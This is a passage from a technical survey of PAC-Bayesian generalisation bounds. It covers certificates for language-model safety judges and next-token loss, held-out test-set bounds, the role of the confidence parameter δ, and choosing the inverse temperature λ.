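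Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified language models that judge whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. They started from five published safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and froze those parameters. The frozen model is part of the prior, so only the adjustment made on the certification data contributes to the KL term.

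The usual way to make such an adjustment is LoRA, which adds a small, low-rank correction to each weight matrix. Its files were between 0.8 and 28 million bits and gave vacuous bounds in every case, even with about 300,000 examples. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer, rounds it to two bits and stores a single scale for all layers. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for the scale. Marking where the file ends brings the total from 80 to 91 bits, or 63 nats. A few more bits record the random seed and the chosen settings.

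On BeaverTails, a safety dataset with 300,567 training examples, the certificates for the five LoRA-GT judges ranged from 0.169 to 0.226, with test errors between 0.162 and 0.213. On Egida, with only 792 examples, they ranged from 0.360 to 0.395, with test errors between 0.143 and 0.204. The LoRA-GT judges give up some accuracy for their tight certificates. Ordinary LoRA judges had test errors of 0.140 to 0.146 on BeaverTails. The guarantee also assumes that nobody trained the frozen models on the certification examples. Outsiders can't easily check this, because BeaverTails has been public since 2023, before the release of these safety models.

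*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) applies the same approach to text, bounding a language model's loss on the next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It has no upper limit, so the paper mixes the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. The complexity C is the model's file length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, the typical gap is as follows.

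| Term | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | C·ln V | 1.2 |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.5 |
| Rounding the weights | measured | 0.1 |
| Variation in the loss | about 0.1·√C | 0.03 |
| Total gap | | about 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, while uniform guessing gives about 11. The bound is far from vacuous but still very loose, since a rise from 2 to 3.8 nats cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by a factor of six. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, an open family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that it tightened as the models grew. They left out the largest model because rounding its weights failed.

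The token-level guarantee covers a fresh next token after each context in the training data, so it doesn't directly cover new documents. A bound for new documents has to use documents rather than tokens as examples, and modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than they have training documents.

Counting bits per parameter also probably overstates how much a model has learned. Finzi and colleagues consider a sender and a receiver with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token using the current model's probabilities, and both then train on it. The total number of bits sent is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the number needed to send the same tokens with the final model gives an estimate of the information that training put into the weights. On the Pythia models, this estimate grew only like the square root of the number of parameters, and it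 would fall below the parameter count at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters. These figures are not certificates, because the subtraction uses an estimate where a proof needs a lower limit.

*Requential Coding* (2026) applies compression based on self-generated training data to the same kind of bound. With 2 billion training tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, the gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. In the same experiments, bounds based on rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model got worse with scale.

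A language model can also supply the prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats the prompt as the learner's choice. A uniform prior over ten-token prompts from a 50,000-token vocabulary gives a KL term of 108 nats, which is too large for a sample of a hundred examples, so the paper uses more informative priors, including some fitted to separate data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI research agents. One agent experiments freely with the validation data and writes a short message, and a second agent rebuilds the predictor from the message and the training data alone. A message of up to B tokens contributes (B + 1)·ln V nats to the bound, or about 1,090 nats for 100 tokens. The paper suggests replacing this with a term based on the probability a language model assigns to the message. At an average of 2 nats per token, a 100-token message would contribute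 200 nats.

### How much prior mass a certificate needs

These methods have one thing in common: they give more prior probability to predictors that will turn out to fit. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated how much is necessary. The lowest value that the fixed-λ bound can reach, over all posteriors, is

−(1/λ)·ln E_P[ e^(−λr̂(h)) ] + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = −λr̂, where r̂ is the training loss and λ the inverse temperature, the minimum of λE_Q[r̂] + KL(Q‖P) over posteriors Q is −ln E_P[exp(−λr̂)]. This minimum depends on the prior P only through its distribution of training losses, so two networks of very different sizes can have the same best bound.

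Suppose the learner wants a ceiling G. In the most favourable case, a share q of the prior has zero training loss and the other predictors are so bad that they contribute almost nothing to the average. That average is then about q, and the ceiling is at most G only if

q ≥ e^(−λG + λ²/(8n)) / δ.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it is e^(−2nG²)/δ. For a ceiling of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, λ is 3,600 and q is 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹. In general, other predictors also contribute a little, so the theorem is somewhat weaker and requires the prior to put at least about 5 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on predictors with a training error below about 1.65%.

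Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that even this tiny threshold is hard to meet. They imagine ten classes of images that fall into 20 equally large clusters, and a prior that recognises the clusters perfectly but labels each at random. The probability that it gets all 20 labels right is 10⁻²⁰, far below the threshold.

However, much of the severity comes from the fixed-λ bound. Restricting this prior to the perfect labelling gives a KL divergence of ln(10²⁰), about 46 nats. With zero training loss, the fixed-λ bound at its best λ is 2.0%, which misses the target, while the kl bound is 0.09%. To certify 1.5% with the kl bound, it is enough for the prior to put 2 × 10⁻²¹ of its mass on predictors with a training error of at most 1%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect tighter bounds to need less mass, and they analysed the fixed-λ bound because it is easy to work with.

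Because the best bound depends on the prior only through the training losses, a prior that produced the same distribution of losses for true labels as for random ones would give the same best bound for both. A good bound on real images is therefore evidence that the prior already favoured the kind of predictor that suits real images. There is little reason to expect this of deep networks with random weights. As fully connected networks become very wide and deep, with the usual scaling of their random weights, their outputs stop responding to the input.

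### Why larger networks can have a smaller KL divergence

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues noticed in 2021 that the KL divergence didn't rise with the size of the network, and sometimes fell. For the Gibbs posterior, the divergence need not grow with the number of weights, as a sum over them might. This posterior reweights the prior by training loss alone, so its KL divergence from the prior equals the divergence between the distributions of the training loss under the posterior and under the prior.

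If the training losses under the prior are roughly normal with standard deviation v, the Gibbs posterior lowers the average loss by λv² and has a KL divergence of λ²v²/2. Neither formula includes the number of weights. At λ = 10,000 and v = 0.001, the KL divergence is 50 nats and the average loss falls by 0.01. With v = 0.0003, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the loss falls by 0.0009.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained their priors on part of the data. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, larger networks generalise better from that part, so predictors drawn from their priors already have a low loss on the remaining examples. Reweighting these predictors lowers their loss less, so the best posterior is closer to the prior. This explanation assumes that larger networks generalise better. For priors fixed without data, Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect larger networks to need a larger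 shift from prior to posterior, at least where extra weights mainly add ways to predict badly. The argument is exact only for the best posterior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used normal distributions, so it applies to their results only if those distributions are close to the best posterior.

### Certificates for trained networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained certificates of 0.16 to 0.22 without using data to centre the prior. The network with the 0.161 certificate had about 471,000 weights, and its KL divergence was only 0.011 nats per weight. The prior and posterior were very close by this measure, but the total divergence was still too large for a tight bound.

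Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior's centre on half the data, then trained a normal posterior by minimising a PAC-Bayesian bound. On MNIST, with all ten digits as separate classes, their certificate was 0.0279 for a fully connected network and 0.0155 for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the certificate was 0.1667 for a 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the data.

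In *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain trained the prior's centre on 20% of the training set for MNIST and on 60% or 70% for CIFAR-10, and the posterior then moved little from the prior. On MNIST the KL divergence was 4.68 nats and the certificate 2.28%, against a test error of 0.82%. On CIFAR-10 the KL divergence was 1.62 nats and the certificate 14.04%, against a test error of 11.33%. Restricting a prior to an event of probability one in five gives a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, so the CIFAR-10 posterior had learned almost nothing beyond the prior.

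All these certificates apply to a randomised or compressed network. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Bazinet and colleagues argue that they may not hold for the original network, which is usually the one people want to use. They therefore certify a surrogate network and add a second guarantee, which bounds how often its answers or losses differ from the original's on separate examples. The original networks had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. Their certificates through PAC-Bayesian surrogates were 4.83% and 28.13%, roughly double the certificates for the surrogates themselves.

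Training the surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest gave the tightest certificates in these experiments, 1.79% and 17.36% for the original networks. This method doesn't need a KL term.

### The dispute over held-out data

A learner that trains a prior on a random subset of the data can use the rest as an ordinary test set, which gives a bound on the prior's centre without a posterior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared this test-set bound with 14 certificates published by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, all at δ = 0.035. Five of the 14 are shown here.

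| Dataset and network | Test error of the prior's centre | PAC-Bayesian certificate | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.0202 | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0104 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 0.1490 | 0.1667 | 0.1560 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.077 | 0.140 | 0.0941 |
| Electricity (prices) | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.2290 |

The test-set bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases, the exception being the electricity data. A test-set bound divides ln(1/δ), or 3.4 nats, by the number of held-out examples. The kl bound starts at 9.2 nats for 30,000 examples and adds the KL divergence. If the posterior had the same error as the prior's centre, the MNIST certificate of 0.0279 would correspond to about 36 nats. For the kl bound to be tighter, the posterior has to lower the loss on the remaining data by more than the extra nats add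 to the bound, and a posterior held close to a well-trained prior can lower it only slightly. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call this use of the theory "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

The usual defence of PAC-Bayesian bounds is that the learner can train on all the data, while a test-set bound requires holding some out. In principle, this is a strong argument when the prior is fixed without data. Lamb and colleagues tested it on their safety judges by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and comparing the test-set bound with the PAC-Bayesian certificate from the full set. When the held-out share was very small, the PAC-Bayesian certificate was tighter by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation, which has 1,344 examples. The test-set bound became tighter at a held-out share of about 10% on these two datasets and about 1% on Aegis, which has 28,984 examples.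 On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

So the advantage lasts only while the test set is very small. A judge that errs on nine of the 79 examples in a 10% test split of Egida gets a test-set bound of 0.22 at δ = 0.05, compared with 0.360 to 0.395 for the compressed judges trained on all 792. The test-set bound also applies to an ordinary LoRA judge, whose test error on Egida was about 0.09 to 0.11 when trained on the full set. Training on 10% less data would have to raise the error a great deal to cancel that benefit. The defence is weaker still for priors trained on half the data, since a posterior within a few nats of its prior has learned little from the other half.

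Lamb and colleagues also defend their certificates as a way to study which properties of a model help it generalise. A test-set bound gives the same guarantee to a thousand-bit adjustment and a million-bit one if their held-out errors are equal, so it can't show any effect of compression. This limitation matters more to a theorist than to someone deciding whether to deploy a judge. When they chose among nine LoRA-GT settings on Egida for the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard model, the setting with the lowest certificate had a certificate of 0.394 and a test error of 0.204. The setting with the lowest held-out error had a certificate of 0.568 and a test error of 0.168. Across all four datasets, choosing by certificate gave an average test error of 0.217, close to the 0.209 from choosing by held-out error.

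## What the confidence parameter means and what it costs

Every certificate in the previous section has a confidence parameter δ, usually 0.05 or 0.035. Its meaning depends on the order of events. In *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023), the learner fixes the prior, δ, the sample size n and λ before the source produces a sample. The sample is the only random thing in the statement, and δ is an upper limit on the probability of drawing a sample on which at least one posterior violates the bound. On every other sample, the bound holds for all posteriors, including whichever one the learner picks.

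δ isn't the probability that a predictor drawn from Q is bad. In the running example (60,000 examples, a training loss of 0.02, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05), the kl bound gave a ceiling of 0.134 on the average risk. If that ceiling holds, it alone implies that at most 0.134/0.5, or 27%, of the predictors drawn from Q have a risk of 0.5 or more.

δ is also not a degree of belief about a particular sample. Suppose a classifier fixed in advance labels 30 test photographs correctly. At δ = 0.05, this certifies a risk of at most 0.095. Someone who knows that the labels came from coin flips knows that the risk is 0.5 and the certificate is false. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because such a classifier gets all 30 right on only about one sample in a billion. Calculating the probability that the risk exceeds 0.095 given this sample would require a probability distribution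 over possible sources of the data, which PAC-Bayesian theory, unlike Bayesian statistics, doesn't assume.

When a bound fails, the true risk usually exceeds it by only a small amount. The fixed-λ bound holds at every δ chosen in advance. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds 10.8 nats to the ln(1/δ) term, which raises the bound by 0.00018 at λ = 60,000. The probability that the true risk exceeds the original bound by more than this is therefore at most one in a million.

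### Why certainty is cheap

Requiring the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ introduces a ln(1/δ) term, because the proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. Each tenfold reduction in δ increases this term by about 2.3 nats. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, reserve the term "high-probability bound" for bounds that depend at most logarithmically on 1/δ.

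Some related bounds grow faster than logarithmically in 1/δ. As the previous section explained, the mutual information between sample and predictor is the average KL divergence when the prior is the average posterior. A bound on one particular sample needs the divergence on that sample, and Markov's inequality only guarantees that this is at most the average divided by δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the average is 50 nats, the limit is 1,000 nats at δ = 0.05 and 50 million at δ = one in a million. Hellström and Durisi reduce this dependence on δ by using higher moments of the divergence. With the second moment, the factor at one in a million is 1,000 instead of a million.

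The effect of δ depends on the size of the KL divergence. With the best λ, the fixed-λ bound exceeds the training loss by √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). The table gives this gap for the running example and for a sample of 30.

| Examples | KL (nats) | δ | ln(1/δ) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.2042 |
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.2044 |
| 60,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.065 |
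| 30 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.20 |

With 60,000 examples, δ accounts for 3 of the 5,003 nats, so even near-certainty barely widens the gap, while a tenfold cut in the KL divergence shrinks it by two thirds. With 30 examples, δ accounts for 2.3 of the 3.3 nats. Asking for 99% confidence instead of 90% then widens the gap by about 0.07, while removing the KL divergence would narrow it by only 0.04.

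A δ of one in a million covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The bound can fail far more often if the examples aren't independent or if some of them were used to choose the prior, and in practice these faults are probably much more likely than one in a million.

### The confidence floor

Even a learner with a perfect prior can't get a fixed-λ certificate as low as it likes. Let the posterior equal the prior and the training loss be zero. Only λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ remains, and its smallest value over all λ is

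√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that no temperature can reach a target at or below this floor. The floor is 0.005 for 60,000 examples at δ = 0.05, and 0.196 for 30 examples at δ = 0.1. In the second case, no prior or training method can produce a fixed-λ certificate of 15%.

The floor comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows as much sampling noise at a low error rate as at one half. The kl bound allows less noise at low error rates, so it can go lower. With Q = P, zero training loss, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives 0.00015, about a thirtieth of the fixed-λ floor. To certify a risk of 1% at this confidence with zero training loss, the fixed-λ bound needs nearly 15,000 examples and the kl bound about 700. An error-free test of a predictor fixed in advance needs 299. Most of the kl bound's advantage disappears as the training loss rises. At a training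 loss of 0.02, with Q = P and 60,000 examples, it exceeds the training loss by 0.0025, half as much as the fixed-λ bound does.

Foong and colleagues note that, when Q = P, the kl bound is the Chernoff test-set bound, kl(r̂‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, with an added ln(2√n) term in the numerator. The Chernoff bound is looser than the binomial tail bound, which is the largest risk at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least δ. For one error in 30 examples at δ = 0.1, the kl bound gives 0.231, the Chernoff bound 0.153 and the binomial tail bound 0.124.

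The difference matters most for small samples, where holding out a test set also hurts training. Foong and colleagues studied this case on artificial one-dimensional classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples, optimising the prior, the learner and the form of the bound by training across many tasks. The resulting PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with Chernoff test-set bounds but looser than binomial tail bounds. Foong and colleagues also show that no choice of convex function makes the generic theorem reduce to the binomial tail bound when Q = P, so closing this gap requires a different proof technique.

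### Average, high-probability and single-draw guarantees

The standard bound is random in the sample and averages over predictors. Two other versions treat these sources of randomness differently.

| Guarantee | Quantity it limits | Penalty divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | average risk over all samples and all draws from Q | average KL(Q‖P) |
| High probability | average risk R(Q) for the sample in hand | KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) |
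| Single draw | risk R(h) of one predictor drawn from Q | ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) |

All three also contain a training loss and the fluctuation term λ/(8n). In the first, the training loss is an average over samples too.

The in-expectation version has no δ and hence no confidence floor. Alquier uses it for most of his tutorial's oracle bounds because the proofs are much shorter. Its weakness is that it bounds only the average risk, which can hide rare but severe failures. A learner that produces a perfect model from 99 training sets out of 100 and an always-wrong model from the last has the same average risk as one whose model errs 1% of the time whatever the training set. The right-hand side is also an average over training sets the learner never sees, so it doesn't certify any one trained model.

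Hellström and Durisi write that the high-probability bound suits a system that draws a new predictor each time it runs, while the single-draw bound suits one that draws a predictor once and keeps it. According to *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022), drawing once is the usual case in practice, and single-draw bounds are the hardest to obtain.

For wide Gaussian posteriors, the two penalties can be almost the same. In the earlier example, a million weights each move by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation and keep the prior's width. The KL divergence is 5,000 nats, and the log density ratio ln(Q(h)/P(h)) has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 100 across draws. At λ = 60,000, one standard deviation changes the bound by 0.0017. The single-draw bound also needs the training loss of only one network, which the learner can compute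 exactly, whereas the standard bound needs an average over Q, which the learner has to estimate from many draws.

The density ratio can be less than one, which makes its logarithm negative. If Q gives a predictor a tenth of its prior probability, the penalty for drawing it falls by 2.3 nats. The bound still holds because δ now covers the draw of h as well as the sample, and a predictor that Q rarely selects adds little to the total probability of failure.

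For the same reason, the learner may not keep redrawing until a predictor has a good certificate. The reported predictor would then not be a single draw from Q, and after k draws the probability that at least one certificate is false can be as high as kδ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also note that the bound is harder to optimise explicitly because the penalty depends on both the sample and the drawn predictor.

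### Sharing δ among several choices

By the union bound, k statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ if each has a failure probability of δ/k, which adds ln k to the confidence term. Ten statements add 2.3 nats and a thousand add 6.9. Alquier applies this to model selection among several sets of predictors, each with its own prior. Set j gets a share p(j) of δ, and the bound for a posterior on that set contains an extra ln(1/p(j)).

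An experiment by Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, shows what happens without this correction. They compared 25 "recipes" for getting answers from the language model gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A recipe fixes, among other things, the prompt and the number of sampled answers that vote on the final one. On each of 3,000 random splits, they chose the recipe with the fewest errors on 150 problems and computed a standard 95% upper limit (the Wilson limit) for its error rate. In 22.5% of splits, the limit was below the recipe's error rate on the remaining problems. For recipes fixed in advance, the limit was too low 4.2% to 6.8% of the time on average across their four sets of recipes.

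Li and Long's own certificate, a kl bound with a uniform prior over recipes, adds ln 25, or 3.2 nats, to account for selecting among them. It never failed in 12,000 splits across the four sets, although a 5% failure rate would have allowed 600 failures. The certificate is safe, but the lack of failures also suggests that it is loose.

Giving a favoured group a larger share of the prior can keep its certificates from loosening as other options are added. In another test, Li and Long gave half of the prior to a default group of recipes and then enlarged the other groups, raising the total from 337 to 2,787 recipes. The certificate for the best default recipe stayed at 0.199, whereas with equal shares for all recipes it rose from 0.203 to 0.212. Spreading the posterior over tied recipes can also tighten the certificate. For another model, three of 27 recipes tied for the fewest errors, and choosing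 among them at random reduced the penalty from ln 27 to ln 9 and the certificate from 0.198 to 0.193.

Li and Long also prove that no method can avoid an allowance for selection in large searches. If the errors of M recipes on n problems are all fair coin flips, any valid certificate for the recipe that appears best must, with high probability, include an allowance of at least ln M − ½ ln n nats, minus a constant. For 25 recipes and 150 problems this lower limit is negative, so the theorem does not rule out smaller allowances in small searches.

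### Looking at the data repeatedly

The sample size must also be fixed in advance. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* notes that a bound for one pre-specified sample size doesn't automatically remain valid at a size the data determine. A learner who recomputes the bound after each new example and stops once it is good enough has in effect selected the most favorable of many bounds. If the learner can keep adding examples indefinitely, the guarantee fails completely. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed error rate of a coin-flipping predictor will, with probability 1, at some point fall below one half by more than the fixed-size gap √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

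A time-uniform bound, also called anytime-valid, holds for all sample sizes at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that any bound can be made time-uniform by giving sample size n a share 6/(π²n²) of δ, since these shares add up to 1. This adds 2 ln(πn/√6) to the ln(1/δ) term. In the running example the increase is 22.5 nats, which widens the square-root gap from 0.2042 to 0.2046. With 30 examples, a KL divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, the increase is 7.3 nats, and the gap grows from 0.23 to 0.42. Grouping the sample sizes into blocks that double in length, giving each block a share of δ, and dividing that share among the sizes in the block reduces the 22.5 nats to about 16.

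Chugg and colleagues avoid the union bound by replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's. Fix η = λ/n. For one predictor h, multiply together the factors e^(η(R(h) − ℓᵢ) − η²/8), one for each example as it arrives, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. By Hoeffding's lemma each factor has an average of at most 1, so the running product behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that never favour the player. Averaging over the prior preserves this property. Markov's inequality limits the probability that the wealth exceeds 1/δ at one chosen time, and Ville's inequality gives the same limit for the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ. The rest of the proof is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior and every sample size t,

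R(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λt/n),

where r̂(Q) is the training loss on the first t examples and n is a target size that the learner chooses beforehand.

At t = n this is the fixed-λ bound, so also being able to check the bound at smaller or larger sample sizes doesn't loosen it at n. The fluctuation term doesn't shrink as t grows. If λ is the best value for size n and the KL divergence stays the same, the gap at n/4 or 4n examples is 25% wider than it would be with the best λ for that size.

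The method matters a great deal for moderate samples. Li and Long certified gpt-4.1-mini on 659 problems after choosing among four recipes. The chosen recipe had an error rate of 0.039 on both the calibration and the held-out problems, and its certificate was 0.109. Of the 21.3 nats in that certificate, 1.4 came from the choice of recipe, 3.0 from δ, 3.9 from the ln(2√n) term and 13.0 from a union bound over all sample sizes. The union bound let them stop at any sample size, and a user satisfied with a certificate of 0.15 could have stopped after 153 problems.

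Most of the 13 nats are avoidable. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite a time-uniform version of the kl bound from Jang and colleagues (2023), which replaces ln(2√n) with ln √(π(n+1)), a slightly smaller term when n is at least 4. With this term, the same data would give a certificate of about 0.078. Li and Long report 0.067 from another time-uniform method, which splits δ equally among the four recipes and tracks the variance of each recipe's losses.

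## Choosing the inverse temperature, and the price of choosing it from the data

The inverse temperature λ is a parameter of the fixed-λ bound, and it also determines the posterior of a learner who minimises that bound. If the posterior Q is held fixed, λ changes only the bound, and the best value of λ has a simple formula. The learner can't use this formula directly because it contains the KL divergence, which is known only after training.

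### The best λ for one posterior

The fixed-λ bound adds two penalties to the training loss. The fluctuation term λ/(8n) grows in proportion to λ, and the KL and confidence terms, (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ, shrink as λ grows. The product of the two penalties is (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(8n), which doesn't contain λ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, and making the penalties equal gives

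λ* = √( 8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) ).

At this value each penalty is half of

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

which is the square-root form of the bound. In the running example (n = 60,000, training loss 0.02, KL divergence 5,000 nats, δ = 0.05), λ* is about 49,000 and the total penalty is 0.204. The table shows what other values of λ do to the same posterior. Its last column gives Catoni's bound, which replaces the fluctuation term with a sharper expression.

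| λ | Fluctuation term | KL and confidence terms | Fixed-λ ceiling | Catoni's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| 30,000 | 0.063 | 0.167 | 0.249 | 0.227 |
| 49,000 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.224 | 0.170 |
| 60,000 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| 120,000 | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.312 | 0.134 |
| 240,000 | 0.500 | 0.021 | 0.541 | 0.154 |

If the learner misses λ* by a factor of c in either direction, the total penalty of the fixed-λ bound is (c + 1/c)/2 times its minimum. A λ that is 10% off raises the penalty by about 0.5%, and one that is off by a factor of two raises it by 25%. Since λ* grows only like the square root of the KL divergence, guessing the divergence to within a factor of four raises the penalty by at most 25%. Worse guesses can raise it much more. If the learner expects a divergence of 5,000 nats and sets λ to 49,000, but the divergence turns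 out to be 500, the penalty is 0.112, when the best λ would have given 0.065.

(The tutorial by Alquier misprints the best λ in its example with a finite class, putting the logarithm in the denominator. For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples the printed formula gives λ = 32, and a gap of 0.24 in place of 0.062.)

### Why the learner can't simply use λ*

The fixed-λ bound holds only for a λ chosen before seeing the sample, because each λ has its own set of samples on which the bound fails. If a learner computes KL(Q‖P) after training and then plugs in λ*, the sample could fall in any of these sets, and the probability of their union may be well above δ.

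Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report this mistake in two published papers, Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021), which both optimised λ on the data when extending the square-root bound to sub-Gaussian losses. Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out the error in 2021, and Hellström and Durisi repaired their proof the same year with a property specific to sub-Gaussian variables.

The formula does hold when the posterior puts all its weight on one predictor h from a countable list. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), and λ* depends on h but not on the data, so the learner can fix a λ for each predictor in advance. If each h gets a share δ·P(h) of the failure probability, the square-root form holds for the whole list with no extra term. This is McAllester's prior-weighted inequality again. The difficulty arises when the posterior is spread over many predictors in proportions that depend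 on the sample.

Sometimes the learner can also get close to λ* without looking at the data. In one of Alquier's examples, the prior is normal and the analysis considers only posteriors whose centre lies within a distance B of the prior's. This caps the KL divergence, so the learner can compute λ from the cap beforehand. Alquier also suggests leaving ln(1/δ) out of the formula for λ, so that λ doesn't depend on the confidence level. In the running example this changes λ from 49,004 to 48,990, which has no visible effect on the bound.

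### Paying for a grid

The general remedy is to fix a list of M inverse temperatures before seeing the data and use the best one afterwards. By the union bound, the guarantee holds for all M at once if ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ).

The penalty is therefore ln M nats, which depends on how the learner spaces the list. With the values 1, 2, 3, …, n, the penalty is ln n, or 11.0 nats in the running example, and rounding λ* to a whole number barely loosens the bound. Langford and Caruana instead used a geometric grid, the powers of e between 1 and n, and Catoni adopted it. This grid has only about 1 + ln n values, so the penalty is about ln ln n. For n = 60,000, the grid has 12 values and the penalty is 2.5 nats.

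A coarser grid increases the loss from rounding λ* to a grid member. On a geometric grid with ratio e, some member always lies within a factor of √e of λ*, so the formula above with c = √e gives a penalty at most 13% too large. The loss is at most 6% at ratio 2 and about 0.1% at ratio 1.1. Alquier's written-out version of the geometric-grid bound is much looser because it divides the KL and confidence terms by λ/e, which raises the best possible penalty by 65%. That version is convenient in proofs, but for a certificate the learner can evaluate the bound at each grid member and keep the lowest value.

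A learner can also leave out candidate values of λ that could never be useful. The KL divergence is never negative, so λ* is at least √(8n·ln(1/δ)). If λ* is above 4n, the square-root penalty is above 1 and the bound is vacuous. In the running example, the remaining range is 1,199 to 240,000, and six values, each e times the one before, cover it. With 30 examples and δ = 0.1, the range is only 24 to 120, and the two values 35 and 80 are enough.

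### Dividing up the KL divergence, or averaging over λ

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues put the grid on the outcome instead of on λ. For each whole number k from 1 to n, the learner computes in advance the λ that would be best if the KL divergence were k, and gives the resulting bound a failure probability of δ/n. After training, the learner rounds the actual divergence up to a whole number and uses the bound for that number. Rounding adds at most one nat, so for a loss in [0,1] every posterior with a divergence of at most n satisfies

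R(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(en/δ)) / (2n) ).

Larger divergences don't matter, since the gap would then exceed 0.7. A second version removes the limit by giving number k a share of δ proportional to 1/k², which replaces ln(en/δ) with ln(eπ²(KL + 1)²/(6δ)). A third simplifies this to an expression with 1.1 times the KL divergence and a constant of 5.6 nats. In the running example, the three versions add 12.0, 18.5 and 506 nats. The third adds the most because a tenth of the 5,000-nat KL divergence is 500 nats.

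This method is attractive because it is general. It needs no explicit formula for the best λ, only that one exists for each k, so it also works for unbounded losses whose fluctuation term is a complicated function of λ. For losses assumed only to have a finite second moment, removing λ from the bound this way adds about 37 nats when n = 60,000. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object to grids on λ because the best value may not lie on the grid, so the result has no closed formula. This is a real obstacle to stating a theorem in closed form, but it matters much less when computing a numerical bound.

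A grid with equal shares is in effect a uniform prior over λ, and the prior can be continuous as well. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace this "method of mixtures" in PAC-Bayesian bounds to Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019). For a loss in [0,1] the calculation is short. Write g for R(h) − r̂(h). Hoeffding's lemma holds for negative λ too, so the learner can average e^(λg − λ²/(8n)) over a normal distribution for λ with mean 0 and variance 4ns, where s is a positive number fixed in advance. The integral is

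(1 + s)^(−1/2) · exp( 2n·g²·s/(1 + s) ),

and its average over samples is still at most 1. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, Jensen's inequality and Markov's inequality then give, for every Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + √( (1 + 1/s)·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ½·ln(1 + s)) / (2n) ).

The bound no longer contains λ. Removing it adds ½·ln(1 + s) nats and introduces a factor of 1 + 1/s, and the best s is roughly twice the KL divergence plus a little. A poor guess of s matters far less than a poor guess of λ, because s enters only through a logarithm and a factor close to 1.

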